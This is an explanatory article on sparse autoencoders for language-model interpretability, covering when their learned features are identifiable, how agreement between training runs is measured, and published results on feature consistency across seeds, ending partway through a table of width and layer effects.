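# Identifiable sparse autoencoders and the consistency of their features across training runs

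## What would make a sparse autoencoder's features identifiable?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Each direction, together with the SAE unit that switches it on, is called a feature. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. For example, a feature might be active on text about tennis and little else. An experimenter can strengthen or suppress that feature and see how the language model's output changes.

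A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, and two runs on the same data often learn different features even if they differ only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. This makes it harder to claim that the features describe the language model rather than the training run. Features are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them regardless of the seed, apart from harmless differences such as their order. Whether this is possible depends on how the activations are composed and what the SAE minimises.

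### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it passes a vector (a list of numbers) through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one chosen point, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. In Pythia-160M, a small open model used as a test case in much of this work, that vector has 768 entries.

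The single entries, or neurons, make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual alternative, the linear representation hypothesis, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the projection of an activation on that direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the assumption as f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the activation for a text x, the columns of the matrix A are the directions, and z(x) lists the strengths, nearly all of them zero. For example, a headline about Djokovic overwhelming Nadal at Wimbledon would involve tennis, the two players, a title match, England and a decisive win, but hardly any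 of the other concepts the model can represent.

There are presumably far more than 768 concepts. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, a space holds no more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so beyond that number some directions must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose each colour is represented by an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. If only red is present, at strength 1, the activation is the red arrow. Its projection is 1 on red and −0.5 on green and blue, and the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the two negative values. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the projection on each is 0.5 instead of the correct value of 1. The scheme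 works as long as few colours occur at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small ReLU networks adopt such arrangements in training, with features at the corners of triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, but left it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough dimensions, and they list representations that do not fit the linear picture. An SAE will still return a dictionary in those cases, even though there is no true dictionary to recover.

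### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, with d entries, into a code z with n entries, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Az + b

W is the encoder's matrix, b is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets most of the entries to zero. The columns of the dictionary A are the feature directions, and the number of columns, n, is the SAE's width. The width is normally much larger than d. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses SAEs for Pythia-160M that have 4,096 features for 768 dimensions, with up to 40 features active at once.

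In the classic version, training adjusts W, A and b to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large stock of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of the code, the sum of the absolute strengths, and λ sets its weight. One would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but that number changes only in jumps: its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent gets no guidance from it. The L1 norm stands in for it and brings a loophole of its own. An SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every column of A, leaving the reconstruction as it was and the penalty at half its value, with no gain in sparsity. Most designs therefore hold the columns at length 1. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*,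 close the loophole differently in their standard SAE, multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

The SAE designs common in this literature differ mainly in how they make the code sparse. In a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the ReLU zeroes negative entries and the penalty pushes positive ones toward zero. Because the penalty grows with the strength of each activation, the strengths come out too small, an effect known as shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of each code and zeroes the others, with k commonly between 32 and 150. BatchTopK instead keeps the Bk largest entries across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated input can have more than k active features and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes values below it and leaves those above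 it unchanged. A Gated SAE uses one pathway to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how strongly. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, which encourages general features to appear in the small inner dictionaries and specialised features in the outer ones. Song and colleagues test a Matryoshka design that uses the BatchTopK rule for its codes.

### Sparse coding, the older method

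Neuroscientists and signal engineers were decomposing natural images and other data in this way in the 1990s. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, sparse coding with a learned dictionary, as alternating between two steps. The first step holds the dictionary A fixed and finds, for each data point x, the code z that minimises ‖x − Az‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The second holds all the codes fixed and changes the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, keeping its columns at length 1. The two steps repeat until there is no further improvement.

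Finding the codes is the step that takes the most computation. With a hard limit of k active features, solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features out of 4,096. Practical algorithms therefore approximate the solution. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for example, repeatedly adds the feature that best fits what is still unexplained and then refits the strengths.

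An SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass instead of searching for it, using one matrix multiplication and the function σ, with the same W for every input. This is called amortised inference, and it lets training run over billions of tokens. The loss from using a formula in place of a search is called the amortisation gap. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that an encoder as simple as the SAE's fails to achieve the best possible recovery of sparse codes.

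This matters for identifiability because the classical guarantees concern the best code for each input, so they apply to an SAE only to the extent that its encoder's output is close to that code. According to compressed sensing (the theory of rebuilding sparse signals from few measurements), if the directions are known, codes with K active features out of N can be recovered with high probability when the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times K log(N/K). For 40 active features out of 4,096, K log(N/K) is about 185. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, which in principle leaves room for recovery, but the constant is unspecified and an SAE has to learn the directions.

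### An example in the plane

A two-dimensional example shows what sparsity contributes. Suppose activations have two entries, the dictionary has two perpendicular directions of length 1, and strengths can, for now, be negative as well as positive. The axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), form one such dictionary. Rotating the pair gives others, such as (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree clockwise turn.

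Suppose the data fill the plane evenly in all directions. Every rotated pair reconstructs every point perfectly, so the reconstruction error is the same for all of them. The average L1 penalty is also the same at every angle, so the angle at which a training run ends depends on the seed.

Now suppose that each point lies on one of the axes: (3, 0), or (0, −2), but never (3, 1). Every pair still reconstructs perfectly if both its features may be active. But the axes need one active feature where a turned pair needs two. For the point (3, 0) the figures are these:

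| Turn of the pair | Active features needed | L1 norm of the code | Squared error if only one may be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 15° | 2 | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| 45° | 2 | 4.24 | 4.5 |
| 75° | 2 | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 1 | 3 | 0 |

At 45 degrees both strengths are 3/√2, about 2.12, so they sum to 4.24. The L1 norm is lowest at 0 and 90 degrees and rises smoothly between them, so gradient descent can follow the slope back to the axes. At 90 degrees the pair is the axes again, in the other order and with one arrow reversed. Sparsity has singled out one dictionary, apart from unimportant differences in order and sign.

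Structure in the data makes the features identifiable only if the limit on active features binds. A TopK SAE with k = 1 reconstructs these data perfectly only when its features align with the axes. With k = 2, it would reconstruct the data perfectly with its features at any angle, so the structure would not help identify the features.

Real dictionaries have more features than dimensions, so even the code can be ambiguous. If we add a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), to the two axes, the point (3, 1) can be written either as 3 times the first axis plus 1 times the second, or as 2 times the first axis plus 1.41 times the diagonal. Both codes are exact and have two active features. An L1 penalty would favor the second code (3.41 against 4), but a TopK SAE with k = 2 has no such penalty in its loss. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that many combinations of dictionary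 and codes can yield the same reconstruction, and that even without noise, the true dictionary is recoverable only under strong assumptions about structure. Theorems that guarantee recovery roughly require that the directions do not overlap too much and that the features appear in enough different combinations in the data.

### When two dictionaries count as the same

Two dictionaries can differ harmlessly in the order, length and sign of their features' directions, provided the code changes to match. If a direction doubles in length, for example, its feature's strength halves. In symbols, A becomes APD and z becomes D⁻¹Pᵀz, where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the features, and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales them and may flip their signs. The product Az stays the same. Rotating a pair of directions, as in the plane, does matter, because at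 45 degrees each feature is active on points from both axes and an interpreter would describe it quite differently.

Song and colleagues first define strong consistency. They hold the data, the design and the settings fixed, vary only the randomness of training, and call two dictionaries A and A′ strongly consistent if A′ = APD for some permutation matrix P and invertible diagonal matrix D. Each feature of one run then has exactly one partner in the other, along the same line. If all columns have length 1, the scaling factors can only be 1 or −1. The definition deliberately excludes looser kinds of similarity, such as two sets of features that span the same subspace or have the same effect on the model.

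Its matching ignores sign, which is right for classical sparse coding but questionable for an ordinary SAE. Active strengths in a ReLU or TopK SAE are positive, so the SAE cannot reverse a direction and compensate with a negative strength. Features along v and −v are active on different inputs, and trained dictionaries often contain such near-opposite pairs. Ignoring sign can therefore match two features that have little to do with each other.

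A comparison of codes would expose the mismatch, and the definition in Nelson and colleagues' paper on SAEs includes one. Take two SAEs with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries A and A′, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The SAE model is nearly identifiable if there are tolerances ε_z and ε_A and a signed permutation Π (a reordering with possible sign flips) such that

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every activation x, and ‖A − A′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_A.

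The same Π must align both the dictionaries and the codes. Aligning the dictionaries does not guarantee that the codes align. The point (3, 1) above had two equally sparse codes over one fixed dictionary, and the paper proves that equally accurate encoders can activate different features even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. The codes matter most to anyone who reads off which features are active on a given sentence.

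The definition's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how large the tolerances ε_z and ε_A can be. If the columns have length 1 and the codes are bounded, any two SAEs satisfy the definition when the tolerances are large enough. The definition is informative only when a theorem or measurement establishes how small the tolerances are.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

The definitions so far do not refer to true features. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that much of the earlier work treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if every solution that minimises its expected loss gives the same representation, up to a stated group of transformations and within a tolerance. It is structurally identifiable if every such solution matches one particular hidden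 quantity behind the data.

How closely two models agree depends on the group of transformations allowed when comparing them. The same paper compared the activations of two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, with no SAE involved. The average error, as a fraction of the spread of the representation, was 0.219 after the best reordering of the neurons, 0.150 after the best rotation and 0.131 after the best linear map. Agreement up to a rotation is respectable for a whole space of activations, but it would be useless for a dictionary because a rotation mixes the features together. SAE researchers therefore look for agreement up to order, scale and sign.

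The statistical definition is also about solutions that minimise the loss, and a training run may not reach one, even when the best solution is unique. Runs can therefore disagree because the loss has several best solutions or because the optimiser failed to find the best one, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which.

In the structural question for an SAE, we assume that the activations arise as x = Tz* plus noise, where T is the true dictionary and z* the true sparse codes. Recovery means that training returns T and z* up to order and scale. If every run did this, the runs would agree with each other up to order and scale. Suppose the first run learns A₁ = TP₁D₁ and the second A₂ = TP₂D₂, where each P reorders the features and each D rescales them. Eliminating T gives A₂ = A₁(D₁⁻¹P₁ᵀP₂D₂), and the bracket is again a reordering with a rescaling. Approximate recovery also implies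 approximate agreement, because the angle between two runs' versions of a feature is at most the sum of their angles to the true feature. If both versions are within 10 degrees of the true feature, they are within 20 degrees of each other. If they are 60 degrees apart, at least one is 30 degrees or more from the true feature.

Poor agreement between runs thus rules out reliable recovery of the true features. One run could still have found them by chance, but we couldn't tell which from agreement alone. The argument also assumes that the SAE has as many features as there are true ones. A wider SAE can contain every true feature in every run and still differ between runs in its extra features.

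A method can give consistent results without finding the true features. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer every time on the same data (ties aside). But it can return at most 768 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so under superposition it must miss most of the true features. Peng and colleagues add that its directions depend heavily on the data used.

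Sparsity can also produce repeatable mistakes. In the plane example, if the two true features, the axes, always occur together at equal strength, every point lies on the diagonal. Representing the point (3, 3) takes two active features with an L1 norm of 6 on the axes, but only one active feature with an L1 norm of 4.24 on the diagonal. An SAE with a single feature, if it trains well, will find the diagonal from any seed. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might coin one word for the two together. If trees and sidewalks always appear together in the data, no dictionary can disentangle them. Training with more seeds would reproduce the combined feature, but an example of a tree without a sidewalk would weigh against it.

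## How is agreement between two training runs measured?

Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, any comparison of two runs has to start by pairing their features up. The usual basis is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that runs A and B each learned three features, with these similarities:

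| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

### Best matches and one-to-one matches

The quickest way to score the table is to take the largest entry in each row. These entries are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so every feature of run A has a partner with similarity above 0.7. Their average, called the mean maximum cosine similarity, is 0.90. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this measure to the first public report on SAEs as an interpretability tool, from 2022.

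The score is too high here because A1 and A2 both have B1 as their best match, and no feature of run A resembles B2. If we take the largest entry in each column instead, we get 0.95, 0.40 and 0.85. These average 0.73, and only two exceed 0.7. Best-match scores can therefore depend on which run comes first.

One-to-one matching removes the ambiguity by allowing each feature only one partner. Three features can pair up in six ways, and the pairing with the highest total is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The total is 2.20, an average of 0.73, with two pairs above 0.7. (Giving B1 to A2 and B2 to A1 would lower the total to 2.05.) For realistic widths the number of possible pairings is astronomical, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) that Song and colleagues propose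 is the average similarity after this matching:

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) · max over π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|

Here n is the width, aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, the reported figure is the mean over all pairs of runs.

The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the SAE's width. One comparison at width 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core processor. Training the SAE again usually takes more compute, although in their experience two or three runs are enough for a stable mean.

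Clashes like the one over B1 seem to be uncommon in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian algorithm paired the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that 97.8% of the features matched under either rule were matched under both. So best-match scoring is a reasonable shortcut, at least for SAEs like theirs, but it is riskier for a dictionary with many near-duplicates.

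### The 0.7 threshold and the encoder

An average of 0.73 could come from three mediocre matches or, as in the example, from two good ones and a bad one. Many studies therefore also report the share of features whose match reaches a threshold, most often 0.7. Paulo and Belrose give some grounds for using a threshold. In their SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features, the similarities of matched pairs form a high cluster and a low cluster, with comparatively few pairs between them. They also had a language model describe each feature. Both descriptions were about percentage signs in a pair with similarity 0.75, while in a pair with similarity 0.44, one was about abbreviations in legal citations and the other about punctuation marks. They picked these pairs for contrast, but Song and colleagues found the same tendency in random samples of matched pairs.

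A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only about half of a direction's squared length lies along its partner. A feature in run A and a feature in run C can both match the same feature in run B and yet be perpendicular to each other. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of features that return reliably fell for every SAE design they tested, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the percentages.

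Each feature has a row in the encoder matrix as well as a decoder direction. The two are often identical at the start of training but can diverge, so Paulo and Belrose compute one Hungarian matching from the decoders and another from the encoders. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. They don't take the absolute value of the cosine, so opposite directions do not count as a match.

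The choice of test can change the result greatly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied several scores to the same small SAEs, which had 1,568 features and were trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of the features had a best decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter test. A paper could report either figure as the "fraction of shared features". The gap is probably smaller for Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, where encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

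### How often a feature returns

A comparison of two runs gives one yes-or-no result per feature, and a third run might give a different one. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimate a reappearance probability for each feature. They pick one run as the anchor and define, for its feature i with direction eᵢ,

pᵢ = Pr(maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, e′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7),

where the e′ⱼ are the directions of a new, independently trained SAE. The estimate is the share of the other runs that contain a match. Their main experiment uses 96 TopK SAEs with width 16,384 and k = 64, all for layer 7 of GPT-2, so each anchor feature has 95 chances to reappear. They call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In counts, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs and an unstable one in at most 4.

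This precision required training 96 SAEs on a billion activations each, which few groups can repeat. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same labels but only three runs in its main experiments. A feature is stable if it has a match in both other runs and unstable if it has a match in neither, and features in between get no label. With so few runs, "stable" is a much looser standard. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 has a 49% chance of matching in both other runs, but would almost never match in 91 of 95. Even in the paper's five-run check, which requires four matches, such a feature would pass 24% of the time.

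### Comparing the codes

All of these scores compare the SAEs' weights, but Nelson and colleagues, in their paper on identifiable SAEs, also measure how closely the codes agree. They match the two dictionaries one-to-one, use the matching to put both runs' codes in the same order, and flip signs where matched directions are opposite. Then they compare the codes that the two SAEs assign to the same activation.

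The first measure is the intersection-over-union of the supports, which is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. If each code has k active features and the two codes share m of them, this is m/(2k − m). The SAEs have k = 40, so an intersection-over-union of 0.40 means that the codes share about 23 of the 57 features active in either. Those 23 are about 57% of each code's active features. Two random sets of 40 features out of 4,096 would share less than one feature on average.

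The intersection-over-union counts a barely active feature the same as a dominant one. The second measure, the normalised L2 error, accounts for strength by dividing the length of the difference between the aligned codes by the average length of a code. Identical codes score 0, and codes of average length with no active features in common score about 1.41. If 23 of 40 features are again common to both codes, and all active features have the same strength, the 17 unmatched features in each code produce an error of √(34/40), or 0.92. A much lower error at the same overlap would mean that the runs differ mostly in weakly active features.

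Disagreement between codes can come from the dictionaries or from the encoders. To separate these two sources, Nelson and colleagues also discard the encoders, compute new codes for each dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit, and apply the same two measures to the new codes.

Errors in matching the dictionaries affect code measures, because a wrong pairing makes identical behaviour look different. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests this on SAEs for the image model CLIP by pairing features first by decoder direction and then by how strongly they respond to each of 50,000 images. For a ReLU SAE, the average correlation between the response strengths of matched features was 0.417 with the first pairing and 0.416 with the second. The ranking of the SAE designs was the same with both pairings.

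### What unrelated dictionaries score

Two dictionaries with nothing in common still get a score above zero. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is roughly normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its typical size is small: Jedryszek and Crook put the mean absolute value at 0.035 for 512 dimensions. But a best match is the largest of many such values, and for a dictionary of width n the largest is roughly

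√(2 ln n / d).

For width 16,384 in 768 dimensions, this is √(19.4/768), or about 0.16, a slight overestimate. One-to-one matching gives a somewhat lower figure because not every feature gets its best match. At width 131,072, the chance level is still only about 0.18. A threshold of 0.7 is far above both values and more than 19 standard deviations above zero, so random directions in 768 dimensions practically never pass it.

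The number of dimensions affects the chance level much more than the width does. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports a mean best match of 0.73 for SAEs trained on a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations. This is 2.44 times the chance level, which was therefore about 0.30. Dividing by chance doesn't make scores from different models comparable, because perfect agreement would be 3.3 times chance in Liu's setting and more than 6 times chance in 768 dimensions.

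*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every score next to its own chance level. SAEs trained on a limited stock of saved activations could look fully trained judging by their reconstruction while the similarity of their decoders was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement between the features' activations lagged behind. The paper also treats scores from different pairs of runs as dependent. Nine training runs form 36 pairs, for example, and error bars that treat those pairs as 36 independent measurements will usually be too narrow.

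Random directions are an easy baseline to beat because real activations don't spread evenly around zero. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the directions of the cluster centres. The average cosine between two centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. Without this correction, dictionaries whose directions stay near the mean look similar whatever they have learned.

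A more demanding control is to train SAEs on an untrained language model. Gerasimov and colleagues did this using a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and the SAE settings the same. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, so the stability they found in the trained GPT-2 does not arise from SAE training on just any transformer's activations.

### Dead features and shared starting points

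Some features die during training, meaning they stop activating and never recover. Dead features get little or no training signal, so their directions may match those of another run no better than chance. If a tenth of the features are dead and score 0.16, while the others average 0.90, the overall PW-MCC is 0.83. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung report a suggestion that differing numbers of dead features partly explain this conflict.

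Leaving out dead features can raise or lower a score. Jedryszek and Crook treat a feature as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. This filter raised the share of features that pass the strict test from 12.5% to 22.5% in one of their configurations and lowered it from 3.2% to 0.6% in another. Their criterion also differs from checking whether a feature ever activates, so even two scores that both exclude dead features may not be comparable.

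PW-MCC also depends on the choice of settings. Song and colleagues tried several configurations of each SAE design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so they compared the designs at their most consistent. Someone who tunes for reconstruction instead may see lower scores.

A seed can determine the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all vary the initial weights and keep the data order fixed, so their scores don't include any disagreement that a new data order would add. Earlier experiments with archetypal SAEs, whose directions are weighted averages of representative data points, varied the data order but started every run from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung point out that these runs would have scored perfect agreement before any training. They recommend starting from different dictionaries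 and plotting the agreement throughout training to show whether the runs converge.

The same problem can affect published collections of SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think that earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of those models probably depended on the shared seed.

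### Checking the scores against a known dictionary

With synthetic data, researchers know the true dictionary and can test whether agreement between runs indicates that they have recovered it. The ground-truth score, GT-MCC, uses the same formula as PW-MCC but replaces the second run's dictionary with the true one. If the two dictionaries differ in width, the formula averages over as many pairs as the narrower one has features.

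Song and colleagues first tried an easy case, with 16 true features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. A TopK SAE with the correct width and k reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE with the correct width. Over five seeds, PW-MCC followed GT-MCC closely during training. The TopK result is good evidence that PW-MCC can stand in for recovery under these conditions. The standard SAE's result is weaker evidence, because in so few dimensions two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6 after one-to-one matching. The standard SAE had barely recovered anything, and its PW-MCC and GT-MCC would be similar simply because both were near chance.

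The two scores diverge when the SAE's width doesn't match the number of true features. With 80 true features and an SAE of width 160, GT-MCC was 0.95 but PW-MCC only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that the SAE learns several good versions of each true feature, and that different runs learn different versions. Part of the gap comes from the formulas, since GT-MCC averages over the 80 SAE features that best match the true ones and PW-MCC averages over all 160. With 800 true features and a width of 80, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

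A low PW-MCC can therefore mean that the SAE missed the true features or that it had more features than there were true ones to learn. To investigate the second possibility, Song and colleagues compute an intersection ratio, which is the share of one run's features matching the truth that are also among that run's best matches with another run. This also requires the true dictionary. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, so nobody can tell which of these synthetic cases applies to it.

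Even a feature that matches a true one may not be suitable for intervention. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether matched features also had causal effects. It reports that up to 77% of them were causally inert in a poor SAE and 9% in an excellent one, including some whose cosine similarity with the true feature was almost exactly 1.

Some newer work therefore tests matched features by their effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Gerasimov and colleagues also describe an anonymous benchmark under review at the journal TMLR in 2026, *Benchmarking Cross-Seed Feature Correspondence in Sparse Autoencoders*.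 It compares matching methods based on cosine similarity with ones based on optimal transport, which can spread one feature's match over several partners. It evaluates each method by removing matched features and substituting one run's features for the other's.

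## How much do the features change from run to run?

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same activations of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. These were TopK SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on the output of a feedforward network. For SAEs with 32,768 features and 8 billion training tokens on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Later studies of other SAEs have mostly found more agreement, but their results conflict on which designs are the most repeatable.

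### Features that always return and features that never do

A shared fraction of 42% could mean that every feature has a 42% chance of returning, or that some features return every time and others never do. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs for Pythia-160M, nine in all, and measured the share of features in one run that had no match in any of the other eight. This share was about 35%, whereas it would be about 1% (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013) if every feature had the same independent chance of returning. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would never have a match however many SAEs one trained, although nine runs are limited evidence for that extrapolation.

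Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 (width 16,384, k = 64). The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a new run would contain a match for about three-quarters of an existing run's features. In each dictionary, about 52% of the features (roughly 8,600) were stable, meaning they were found in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% (roughly 1,600) were unstable, meaning they were found in at most 5%. The other 38% were in between. Another table in the same paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for what appears to be the same configuration, so a difference of a few percentage points between settings is weak evidence that the settings matter.

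Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M after layer 8, with width 16,384 and k = 20. The average similarity between matched features from different runs (PW-MCC) was 0.82. When they matched the features of two runs, 83% of the pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.58.

This is the same language model for which Paulo and Belrose found 42%. Part of the gap comes from their stricter test, which requires a similarity of 0.7 in the encoder as well as the decoder. But their SAEs were also twice as wide and were trained on a feedforward output rather than the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues, using decoder directions alone, classed only 8% to 11% of features as unstable, depending on the layer, in residual-stream SAEs of the same width (32,768) on Pythia-160M. None of the three papers separates the effect of the stricter test from that of the different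 activations.

### Frequent and rare features

Features that are active more often tend to return more reliably. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two of their TopK runs on Pythia-160M by how often the features were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 127 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2,542 |
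| 54.1–1,200 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 10,013 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 3,548 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 33 |

The rarest features are the least consistent, but they are so few that they account for only about 2% of the total shortfall from perfect similarity. Nearly 60% of the shortfall comes from the middle row, because most features are there. Improving only the rarest features would therefore hardly change this SAE's score.

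The grouping may slightly exaggerate the trend. Song and colleagues group each pair of features by the lower of their two activation frequencies, so a common feature wrongly matched with a rare one adds a low similarity score to a low-frequency group.

In the GPT-2 experiment, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Frequency and stability were less consistently related in the feedforward SAEs of Paulo and Belrose. Their most frequent features had partners in all eight other runs and their rarest had partners in none, but between these extremes the trend reversed in places. Many features without a partner were active more often than features found in every run, so frequency alone is a poor guide to whether a particular feature will appear in another run.

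### Sparsity, width and layer

Allowing more features to be active at once makes TopK SAEs less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose saw this on Pythia-160M, and Gerasimov and colleagues measured it on GPT-2. As k rose from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the stable share of features fell from 61.9% to 49.9% and the unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8%. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the SAE captures) rising from 0.862 to 0.902.

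Song and colleagues argue that consistency should also suffer if k is too small, because the SAE has to merge features or leave some out. If k is too large, the SAE can use any of several near-duplicate features. They tried k = 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. On Gemma-2-2B, with an SAE width of 65,536, TopK was most consistent at k = 80, an intermediate value, as the argument predicts. On Pythia-160M it was most consistent at k = 20, the smallest value they tried, so the peak could be at a lower k.

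Another test of the argument used synthetic data with 40 true features, 8 of them active in each data point. Recovery of the true dictionary peaked at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it. But the data had only 8 dimensions, so any 8 independent directions could reconstruct every point exactly. The experiment therefore has little bearing on language models, where k is far smaller than the number of dimensions.

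The evidence on width is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs for Pythia-160M shared a smaller fraction of their features, and they concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the width on three language models, again with TopK SAEs. Each cell gives the unstable share followed by the stable share:

| Model and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
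|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% / 44.7% | 6.6% / 44.0% | 5.1% / 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% / 42.1% | 10.9% / 55.8% | 4.9% / 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% / 46.1% | 7.7% / 52.7% | 11.4% / 45.6% |
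| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% / 65.3% | 2.7% / 64.7% | 2.1% / 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% / 56.3% | 1.2% / 54.8% | 2.4% / 48.2% |
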